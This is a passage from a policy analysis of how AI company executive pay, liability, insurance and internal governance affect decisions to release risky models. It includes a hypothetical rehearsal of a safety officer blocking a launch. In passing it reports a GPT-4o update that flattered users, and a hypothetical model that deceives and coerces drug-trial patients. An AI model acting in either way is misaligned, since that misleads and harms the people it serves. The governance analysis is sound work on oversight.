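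Nadella's performance shares, with a target value of $50 million, depended on revenue growth and shareholder returns. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reports that Nadella's total pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million for the year to June 2026, and that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue reduced his cash bonus.

### Does harm fall, or only reporting?

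Safety bonuses often depend on figures that their recipients can influence, so a lower injury rate may mean fewer injuries or just fewer reports. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found only six studies that assessed workplace safety incentives. Two examined whether the incentives reduced injury reporting, and neither found that they did. But experts told the office that prizes for low injury rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries.

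A 2013 survey of apprentice carpenters by Hester Lipscomb and colleagues suggests that punishment affects injury reporting more than rewards do. Workers whose employers disciplined people for getting hurt were about half as likely to say that injuries were reported. Incentive programmes otherwise made little difference. More than 30% of the apprentices said that colleagues rarely or almost never reported injuries, so a bonus based on reported injuries would have rewarded managers partly for injuries they didn't know about. These studies covered workers rather than executives, but an executive's figures also depend on whether people lower down decide to report.

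There is also evidence that financial targets can cause harm, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that US companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Heavier workloads and unusual spending cuts accompanied the injuries. An AI company under pressure to meet a revenue forecast could similarly cut testing time.

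Lucian Bebchuk, who co-wrote the study of pay at Bear Stearns and Lehman, concluded in 2022 with Roberto Tallarita that paying executives for meeting social goals may benefit the executives more than the people the goals are meant to help. They examined the companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, and found that just over half used such goals in setting their chief executive's pay. The goals usually covered a narrow part of what workers, customers or the public might need, so they could draw effort away from the rest. Most companies also published too little for outsiders to judge whether the executive had earned the money.

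Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor, however, reported in 2019 that large US companies had lower emissions and more environmental innovation after they added social and environmental goals to executive pay. The companies chose when to add these goals, so they may have been planning to improve anyway. Karen Maas found in 2018 that such goals did not improve companies' social performance in general, but that specific numerical targets did, which is consistent with Bebchuk and Tallarita's criticism of vague goals. But Transocean's targets were also numerical, so a numerical target helps only if it measures the danger that matters.

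### What AI companies do now

Among companies with a published policy on severe AI risks, Microsoft comes closest to tying its chief executive's pay to AI safety results. Its directors score Satya Nadella on security, on products and customers, and on culture, but its 2025 proxy statement does not appear to include a separate measure for the safety of AI models.

We found no link between executive pay and safety in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on the cover of its share-sale filing or in press reports of the filing's pay figures. The 2026 awards that Reuters described depended on staying with the company or on completing the listing. We also found no such link in OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. Private contracts could still contain one, but investors and the public can't assess a safety bonus they don't know about.

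### Possible measures for an AI company

An AI company could consider four measures for a safety bonus. The last column gives a judgement on whether each would have warned of failures that are now well known.

| Measure | How executives could game it | Who should score it | Early warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incidents | Classify them as minor, or investigate less | A regulator or outside reviewer | Poor, since the harm comes first |
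| Overdue safeguards | Set late deadlines, or mark weak fixes as finished | Technical staff working for the special committee | Good only for known weaknesses |
| Outside reviewers' findings | Choose lenient reviewers, or narrow what they see | Reviewers assigned by someone else | Possible, with enough access |
| Reports by staff | Discourage them | The special committee, using anonymous surveys | Good in several cases |

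An incident count depends heavily on how "incident" is defined. If OpenAI's executives had earned bonuses for having few serious incidents, they would have had another reason to accept their responders' advice that nobody needed to stop the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in. California's SB 53 helps a little, because it requires large developers to report certain critical incidents to the state under a legal definition that executives can't change.

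A list of overdue safeguards is useful when the company already knows about a weakness. It would not have revealed the problem with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had no specific test for this before the release, so no safeguard was overdue. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, which was a better warning than any of the numbers, but the company went ahead because the results of user trials and its formal tests looked good.

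Outside reviewers can also notice problems that have not yet caused harm, as METR did when it questioned Anthropic's monitoring in October 2026. But if an executive's bonus depends on having few critical findings, the executive will want a friendlier reviewer or a narrower review. The company should tie pay to reviewers' findings only if the trust, a regulator or a common fund assigns the reviewers. Even then, it should count the serious findings that remain unresolved after an agreed period rather than all the findings made, so that executives don't lose pay for having a thorough reviewer.

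Staff also gave early warnings at Boeing, where certifiers reported pressure two years before the first 737 MAX crash, and at Wells Fargo. But staff reports are the measure that bonuses would most easily distort. Managers would have a reason to silence people if they were rewarded for few reports, and rewarding many reports would produce trivial complaints. Reports should therefore lead to an inquiry without directly affecting anyone's bonus. The committee could survey staff anonymously on whether they feel able to object to a release, but it should keep the results out of the bonus formula, or managers would coach their teams on the answers.

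It would be safer to tie the chief executive's bonus to completed safety work than to good test results. The company could withhold the whole annual bonus until the special committee confirmed that every required test had taken place, that it had received the raw results, and that no serious weakness had gone unfixed past its deadline without the committee's consent. Because the bonus would be the same whether a model passed or failed its tests, it would give the executive no reason to prefer a pass. The committee should also approve the list of tests, because the executive could otherwise meet the condition by keeping the list short.

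The company should also stop paying bonuses for launches and give revenue much less weight. Executives who already own shares would lose little motivation, and the change doesn't require anyone to measure safety.

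## Why pay cannot make an executive bear the cost of a catastrophe

An executive who approves a disastrous release can lose at most their bonus, deferred pay and all their shares. Once the harm exceeds what they could ever pay, any further harm costs them nothing more. Such an executive is judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay for the harm they might cause, so liability does not fully deter them.

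### Penalties stop at what a person owns

Shavell (1986) set out the economics in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way. Suppose this person can spend $2,500 to cut the chance of the $100,000 accident from 10% to 6%. The precaution is worth buying, because it prevents $4,000 of damage on average. But it saves the buyer an average of only $1,200 (4% of $30,000), so a selfish person won't buy it.

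The same gap affects whether someone does something dangerous at all. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can't lose more than its $100 million.

His condition for going ahead fits the release of an AI model with one addition, the chance that a penalty is never collected. Let G be what the executive gains by releasing the model now instead of waiting, and W everything the executive can lose. Let p be the chance that the release causes a catastrophe, and q the chance that the executive then actually pays the penalty. An executive who cares only about the average financial result will release the model if

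G > p × q × W

Several factors may keep q below 1. Investigators may never trace an epidemic to the model that helped someone start it. A lawsuit may fail, or insurance the company bought for its executives may pay in their place.

For the hypothetical chief executive, G is the $750 million that a delay would cost, and W is the $15 billion stake. If the penalty is certain, the threshold is the 5% already worked out for an executive who thinks only about the shares. If q is one half, releasing the model pays whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. An executive who dislikes gambling would hold the model back at a somewhat lower chance. Deferred pay makes almost no difference, since seven years of unpaid awards would lower the 5% threshold only to 4.97%.

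The size of the harm doesn't appear in the formula. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health losses from Covid-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone. A release with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm has an expected social cost of $100 billion. The chief executive's expected penalty is at most 1% of $15 billion, or $150 million, and the gain from releasing is $750 million. Neither the penalty nor the gain would change if the possible harm were $100 trillion.

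Shareholders would make the same choice, because a delay or a disaster would cost them the same percentage of their holdings as it would cost the executive. Aligning executives' interests more closely with shareholders', the usual aim of executive pay, therefore doesn't help here.

### When nobody is left to collect

If a model caused human extinction, there would be no court to impose a penalty and nobody to receive the money. In the formula, q is zero, so the expected penalty is zero no matter how much the executive owns. A longer deferral or a tougher clawback clause can't change this, because both work only if the company still exists.

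Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, counts extinction among the harms that no lawsuit could compensate. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he also includes disasters that stop the legal system from working and those too expensive for any company or insurer to cover, such as the deaths of a million people. Governments often pay when private money runs out, but Trout points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that no court could collect damages from them for extinction either.

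### The executive would die too

The best objection to the argument so far is that executives have reason to fear extinction whatever their contracts say, because they would die along with everyone else. A model by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, helps show how strong this objection is.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, perhaps 10% a year, but brings a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). People should keep using the AI until

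v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from consuming slightly more. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American, who consumes around $40,000 a year and values a year of life at around $250,000.

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so it makes sense to continue until people are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In Jones's model, u(c) is ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1, where ū is a constant that makes life worth living.

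| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total extinction risk accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The results are very sensitive to the risk. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is only 5, and people should not use the AI at all.

Jones calculates what is best for a whole society, but the number of people cancels out of the equation, so a selfish person who shared equally in the benefits would make the same choice. To that person, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certainty that a random 10% of people will die. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse.

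In a second version of the model, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts the AI. It should accept any risk below

δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI

where U₀ is total wellbeing without the AI and U_AI is total wellbeing if the AI arrives safely. With 10% growth and a γ of 2, the limit is 4.9%. If the AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the limit jumps to 29%. Extra money matters less and less to someone who is already rich, but extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. An executive who expects AI to cure most diseases could therefore be afraid of death and still accept an enormous risk of extinction.

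These limits apply to a choice between having advanced AI and never having it, but the choice before a release is usually between now and later. On Jones's figures, waiting six months for the lower death rate would add 0.25 percentage points to a person's chance of dying. A selfish person who cared only about survival would accept roughly that much extinction risk to avoid the wait, even if this one model brought all the medical benefits.

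### What fear of death leaves out

Jones's model implies that rich people should be especially cautious, since they gain the least from more money. Suppose the chief executive spends $40 million a year, a thousand times the American average, and a release would raise that by 5%. The executive should then accept an extinction risk of at most about 1 in 150,000 if γ is 2, or about 0.4% if γ is 1. Losing the shares only starts to deter the executive at a risk of 5%, so fear of death should restrain a billionaire much more than any pay rule.

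But the executive is still counting only their own death. A 1 in 150,000 chance of killing eight billion people means more than 50,000 deaths on average, and a 0.4% chance means about 30 million. Everyone else takes the same risk without receiving any of the $750 million. They may get other benefits from the model, such as better medicine, and if those benefits reached everyone equally, the executive's interests would be much closer to theirs. Their interests differ most when the executive's reward is money, status or winning a race.

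In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. US agencies usually value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the expected cost of the risk is $10 for the decision-maker's own life and $80 billion for everyone's lives, compared with an expected gain of $50 billion. Using a lower value for lives in poorer countries could bring the $80 billion below the expected gain, unless the calculation also includes people not yet born.

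Even selfish people should want far more spent on AI safety than they would spend alone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's income. Across his simulations, the best level of spending to reduce AI's existential risk averages over 8% of national income, even with no weight on future generations. But an executive who delays a model personally bears a large part of the loss, while everybody benefits from the added safety, so executives' fear for their own lives will not make them cautious enough.

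Fear of death deters an executive even less if they believe a rival will go ahead anyway. Suppose a release carries a 3% risk of extinction, and the executive is 90% sure that a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model. If two such models are no more dangerous than one, waiting reduces the risk only from 3% to 2.7%. The executive gives up $750 million for a tenth of the safety that waiting would bring if no competitor were going to release. If the competitor is less careful, an executive who fears death may even have reason to release first. Executives at several companies can all reason this way, and each will then be right that the others won't wait.

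How much an executive fears a catastrophe also depends on how likely they think it is. Someone who sincerely puts the risk at one in a billion will hardly fear it, and the earlier evidence on conflicts of interest suggests that a person with $15 billion at stake may find low estimates unusually convincing.

### Four ways to make the penalty larger or more certain

Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make dangerous companies pay for more of the risk they create. The cost would fall mainly on the company, but an executive who owns 1% of the company would bear 1% of that cost. The proposals vary widely in what they cover.

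| Proposal | Harm up to about $20 billion | Harm in the trillions | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra damages after a near miss | Ordinary damages already apply | Covered if a smaller accident comes first | Covered if a smaller accident comes first and the risk was tiny |
| Compulsory insurance | Mostly covered | Only the first part | Not covered |
| A bond posted in advance | Covered up to its value | Only the first part | Not covered |
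| A fee paid before training | Covered | Covered if the estimate is right | Covered for tiny risks |

### Damages after a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to charge companies for catastrophes that could have happened but didn't. When a model causes limited harm that could have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. The company would then pay before a catastrophe, while courts could still collect the money.

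*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil's explanation of the calculation, describes a model that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and some of them fall ill. The model has shown that it is misaligned without causing a disaster, but its developer couldn't have known that the failure would be so mild. Each patient's share of the punitive damages is

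S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it at the time of release. C_P is the patient's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total for all patients. E_P measures how much preventing this patient's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of E_P across all the injuries.

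Suppose the model had a one in a million chance of causing extinction, an expected loss of $80 billion at $10 million a life. One patient is due $1 million of a total of $100 million. If preventing that patient's injury would have reduced the catastrophic risk by the average amount, the patient receives 1% of $80 billion, or $800 million. If it would have reduced the risk by only half as much, the award falls to $400 million. Across all the patients, the company pays $80 billion, which costs an owner of 1% about $800 million. A penalty of that size would be comparable with the gain from not delaying, although the executive would still discount it by the chance that no such accident occurs.

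The proposed damages for near misses can make companies pay for small chances of extinction, but not for the large ones that matter most. If the chance of extinction had been 1%, N would be $800 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again.

A court also can't award these damages without a near miss, so they don't reach a model that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe. Weil accepts, in a reply on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might also learn to prevent the embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. His formula is meant to discourage this by putting most of the damages on accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the larger risk, but somebody has to estimate how much it would have reduced that risk.

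Trout doubts that courts could do it consistently, and thinks companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil answers that juries need only be right on average, because a company deciding whether to release a model responds to the damages it expects to pay. That is reasonable if juries' errors are random, but not if juries tend to misjudge an unprecedented danger in the same direction. Existing US law is another obstacle, since it generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness.

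### Compulsory insurance

A law could require a company to insure itself against catastrophic harm before releasing a model. The premium would make the company pay now for a distant risk, and an insurer that expected to lose money could refuse to cover the release. Weil sees this as a way to bring in a more cautious judge when executives underestimate the danger.

Insurance can also make a company less careful. In Shavell's analysis, compulsory cover leads to the right precautions if the insurer can observe them and adjust the premium. If it can't, the company has less to lose from an accident than it would without insurance. His example is an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of insurance. It may skip better staff training that the insurer can't see, even though it would have paid for that training to protect its own $200 million if it were uninsured. An insurer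 of AI companies would face this problem because a safety team's honesty and thoroughness are much harder to inspect than a sprinkler system.

The insurance industry also has limited money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover, which is 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could pay that much itself. Even using company finances from mid-2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, Trout concluded that insurers could do less about companies' inability to pay than about overconfident founders, the race for customers and the shortage of safety research that benefits every company.

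For those purposes, he recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, through a specialist insurer that a few leading developers might own together. Nuclear operators already jointly own such an insurer, which helps them police each other. They have reason to do so because an accident at one plant damages the whole industry.

Under the US Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, nuclear operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for the rest, according to Trout and colleagues. A similar scheme for AI could compensate many more victims. But taxpayers would bear any loss above the industry's share, so the executive would have no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $20 billion one.

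### Paying before the harm

A bond deals with the risk that nobody collects the penalty. The company or executive places money with an outside trustee before the release and loses it if the model causes a specified harm. Suppose the chief executive could turn $5 billion of the stake into such a bond, ignoring tax, and q for the other $10 billion was one half. The expected penalty would rise from p × $7.5 billion to p × $10 billion. The release would then be worthwhile for the executive up to a 7.5% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%, which is an improvement but still far too high.

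A larger bond soon becomes unaffordable. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studies a related rule that requires people to have a minimum amount of assets before they may do something dangerous. Such rules can improve decisions, but they also exclude people who could do it responsibly but lack the money. No AI company has $10 trillion, so requiring a bond that covered a disaster on that scale would amount to a ban.

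Outside investors in a catastrophe bond earn high interest but lose their money if the disaster happens. That money can fund compensation, but the investors bear the loss instead of the executive. The bond's price might reveal what investors think of the risk, though Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could know enough about a developer's models to judge it well.

If developers pay a fee before training, the government doesn't have to collect it after a disaster. Under Trout's proposal, developers of the largest models would pay the government according to the risk of each training run, and the money could fund safety research. A 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm would mean a fee of $100 billion. The chief executive's 1% share of that fee would be $1 billion, more than the $750 million cost of a delay, so the executive would be better off financially by waiting if the delay made the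 model safe enough to avoid most of the fee.

The main difficulty is then estimating the risk rather than collecting the money. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them in a way that rewards honest answers. The government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. Even so, if experts disagreed about whether the risk was 1% or 0.01%, the fee could be either $100 billion or $1 billion. For a 1% chance of extinction, the fee would be $800 trillion, which again amounts to a ban. If the government is confident enough in its estimate to charge that much, it could prohibit the training run instead.

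### What a company can penalise before a disaster

Pay works much better against conduct that a company can detect while everyone is still alive. An executive who hides a test result or releases a model without approval knows for certain that they are breaking a rule, so there is no small chance p to reduce the penalty. They should expect to lose money by breaking it if

q × W > G

where q is now the chance that someone discovers the breach in time to take the money, and W is the pay the company can take.

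Suppose a hidden bad result has a 60% chance of being discovered. A hired manager with $15 million in shares would lose $750,000 from a delay that cut the share price by 5%. Putting $1.5 million of the manager's deferred pay at risk gives an expected penalty of $900,000, which is more than the manager would save by hiding the result. The founder with $15 billion in shares would save $750 million by hiding it, but the $10.8 million deferred from one year's pay gives an expected penalty of only about $6.5 million. If nearly $2 billion from the founder's share sales were held in a locked account, the expected penalty would be well over $1 billion, against a gain of $600 million.

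Shavell's analysis of negligence explains why rules about conduct can work on people who couldn't pay for an accident. Under the negligence rule, someone who takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. The person with $30,000 who wouldn't spend $2,500 on a precaution would now buy it, because it would remove the whole 10% chance of losing $30,000, which is worth $3,000. They would do so even though they still couldn't pay for the accident. Making a bonus conditional on completed tests uses the same principle to make honest testing worthwhile without putting a price on a catastrophe.

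Ending launch bonuses reduces G, so executives lose less money by delaying. This works even for extinction, where no penalty can work, because nobody has to collect money afterwards. When q is zero, an executive who cares only about money will release the model for any gain, however small, so the company has to remove the gain.

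## Testing the whole arrangement against a costly delay

A company can have a register of interests, a special committee, a safety officer and strict pay rules, and still release a model it should have held back. The board can look for weaknesses by rehearsing a costly delay. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes testing whether someone has clear authority to pause, whether the company can afford the pause, and what happens to anyone who bypasses it.

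### Rehearsing a refusal

In this hypothetical case, the $1.5 trillion company plans to release a model on 15 June, and its sales team has promised delivery to 40 large customers that day. As in the earlier example, the safeguards must stop at least 48 of 50 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and the March test plan counts attempts that use confidential information.

On 1 June the results show that the safeguards stopped only 46 attempts. The testing system sends the raw data to the safety officer and the special committee at the same time. The officer refuses to approve the release, which immediately holds the model back, and asks for 200 new attempts. The officer also writes down the reasons for refusing and what would justify a release.

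The chief executive objects in writing on 2 June, arguing that two of the four successful attacks relied on confidential information. The objection begins by disclosing the chief executive's $15 billion stake, and the testers get a copy so that they can correct it. The finance chief gives the committee an estimate, prepared by the finance team in March, of what a delay would cost. The company's lawyers bar everyone who knows about the dispute from trading the company's shares. On 3 June the committee asks two outside reviewers for opinions, because the officer has marked the decision as close.

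The committee hears both sides and questions the testers on 8 June. The March plan settles the argument about confidential information. On 9 June the members sign a decision to hold the model back until the safeguards stop at least 192 of 200 new attempts, the same 96% standard as before. The sales team tells customers that day. The members will review the case by 13 September, 90 days after the planned release.

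Only the committee can override the officer's refusal. If it did, the members who voted to override would have to sign a record of their reasons before the release.

### What 90 days would cost

Sharma suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief be asked to model a 90-day delay. The exercise checks whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. The 90 days is a stress test, not a recommended length. The table gives invented figures for the 90 days from 15 June, when the company has $40 billion in cash.

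| | Release on time | 90-day delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue from existing models | $30 billion | $29 billion |
| Revenue from the new model | $6 billion | Nothing |
| Computing bills | −$24 billion | −$23 billion |
| Salaries and other costs | −$7 billion | −$7 billion |
| Refunds to customers promised delivery | Nothing | −$1 billion |
| Change in cash | +$5 billion | −$2 billion |
| Cash at the end | $45 billion | $38 billion |

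The delay leaves the company $7 billion worse off. Computing bills hardly fall, because the company reserved the capacity months ago and can rent out only a little of it.

Suppose the company's lenders can demand repayment if its cash falls below $35 billion. With $40 billion at the start, the company can afford the delay. But if it had spent another $5 billion on computing in May, it would end the 90 days with $33 billion, and the committee would have to choose between releasing the model and risking a default. The board should therefore require at least $37 billion in cash on the planned release date, and preferably more. It should also let the officer require customer contracts to allow safety delays without refunds.

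Bonuses can also turn the staff against the pause. The company expects revenue of $133 billion for the year, or $126 billion with the delay. If its 10,000 employees share a $1 billion bonus pool only when revenue reaches $130 billion, the testers who found the problem will cost themselves and each colleague $100,000. The company can avoid this by promising in advance to lower the target by whatever revenue a safety pause costs.

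The chief executive's shares are a bigger problem. A $7 billion loss is about 0.5% of the company's value, so if the share price fell by only 0.5%, the chief executive would lose about $70 million. The earlier figure of $750 million assumed a 5% fall, which would mean investors feared lasting damage. The company may be able to limit the fall by explaining what must change before the release, but even $70 million is several times a typical year's pay.

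### When somebody bypasses the pause

On 22 June a sales manager, afraid of losing a customer, gives it a "preview" of the model. An engineer notices the model's name in the customer's usage records. Whether the committee finds out depends on where the engineer's report goes.

Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company must investigate promptly, document its findings and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. It must notify the board promptly if it substantiates the report and finds a material safety risk. Otherwise, the board learns of it in a quarterly update. If the last update was in mid-June, directors might not learn of an unresolved report until mid-September, when the 90 days would be over.

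Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct to go to at least one board member. Under an earlier policy, such reports went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. The current wording would still allow that, because the president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director. The policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive.

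California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. Large developers must let staff who work on severe risks report dangers anonymously. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, though a report need not go to anyone accused in it. But the law might not protect the engineer in the example, who runs servers rather than assessing risks.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites reports about possible breaches of law or company policy and about serious safety risks to society, whereas AIWI notes that Anthropic's channel is only for breaches of its scaling policy. OpenAI also confirms that staff can go to government agencies, including California's attorney general. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. By contrast, xAI told Future of Life Institute's survey of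 AI companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that it had a policy but did not make it public.

A company could improve on all of these rules by sending every report of a bypass directly to the special committee's lawyer within a day, before managers decide whether the report has merit. Anonymity offers limited protection, because perhaps only three engineers can see those usage records. Those engineers need to know that they couldn't be dismissed without the committee's approval.

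Once the committee hears about the preview, it cuts off the customer's access and freezes the unpaid awards of the manager and anyone who approved the preview. Sharma also recommends a plan to correct the weakness. In this case, the company could change its software so that nobody can give a customer access to a model without the required signatures.

Safeguards can also lapse without anyone trying to bypass them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and its policy requires it to report important departures from the safeguards it has described. But 11 months is a long time, and a channel for staff to report problems helps only if somebody notices them. Anthropic also commissions an outside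 review of its main procedures about once a year, but automatic daily checks that each safeguard is running would find such a lapse much sooner.

### Signs that the rules exist only on paper

Outsiders can't watch a rehearsal, but they can look for five warning signs: the company has never refused a release, approvals are dated after the release, rules change just before they would apply, safety staff leave without explanation, and important seats stay empty. Each can have an innocent explanation, so a pattern is more informative than one example.

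On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised security concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has cited the delay of an earlier Mythos model as a costly step Anthropic took for safety.

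These delays are good evidence that both companies will sometimes give up revenue, but weaker evidence that anyone can overrule the chief executive. Altman had been calling for a slowdown himself, and Amodei presents the Mythos delay as something to be proud of. No one at either company is publicly known to have refused to proceed when the chief executive wanted to.

OpenAI also set a vague condition for ending its training pause. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but didn't specify the safeguards or who had to be confident. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives later asked OpenAI to maintain the pause until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Outsiders could more easily check whether that condition had been met.

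AI companies rarely publish signed and dated decisions, so late documents are easier to spot than late approvals. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of its tests and risks, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety. That may be true, but a company could call a release "experimental" to avoid almost any deadline.

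Anthropic has twice narrowed a rule shortly before it applied. On 14 May 2025 it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that its next security standard had to withstand, according to the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026). It activated that standard eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks the standard addressed.

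On 8 July 2026, a week before the assessment date in its August Risk Report, Anthropic changed the automated research threshold. It clarified that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. It declared the threshold met four months later, so the change did not let it avoid the finding for long. Still, its policy allows it to publish an amendment on the day the amendment takes effect. A better rule would keep the old version in force for any model already in testing.

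David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026 and explained why in an essay. He argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and blamed a culture of rushing from one launch to the next, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

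The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni are harder to judge. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He and colleagues describe him as the technical contact for the investigation. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish, but independent directors could review the case and publish a short finding. That would reassure staff more than a statement from the management that fired the three researchers.

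Anthropic has also had empty seats on its board and its trust in 2026. These vacancies leave fewer people to object, but they are not evidence that executives were avoiding scrutiny, because good candidates take time to find and the trust fills these seats itself.

### Which remedies need each other

The board can repeat the June rehearsal with one part missing. The table shows how a single gap could defeat the others.

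| Missing part | What could happen |
| --- | --- |
| Protection from dismissal | The chief executive replaces the officer on 2 June, and the successor approves the release |
| Automatic test results | The committee hears only that the safeguards passed "after adjustment" |
| A cash reserve | The committee upholds the refusal, then reverses it when lenders complain |
| A staff reporting channel | The preview continues until the customer mentions it in public |
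| Signed approvals | Nobody can prove that the preview was unauthorised, so the manager keeps the bonus |

Taking away the officer's shares without protecting the officer's job could even make the officer less independent. An officer with $8 million in shares can afford to be fired, while one with only a salary may depend completely on a chief executive with $15 billion.

Some remedies also conflict. Outside reviewers need staff to speak candidly, but strict secrecy rules make that dangerous for staff, as the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR suggests. The company should agree in writing, before a review starts, on what its employees may share and whom to ask when they're unsure. An employee who follows that agreement should be safe from punishment even if the company later regrets it.

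Fixed terms protect committee members from a founder who dislikes their decisions, but also make it harder for a trust to replace members who approve everything. The trust could keep its power to remove members, except while the committee is considering a release. During that time, the trust can use the 30-day postponement proposed earlier if it thinks the members are about to make a serious mistake.
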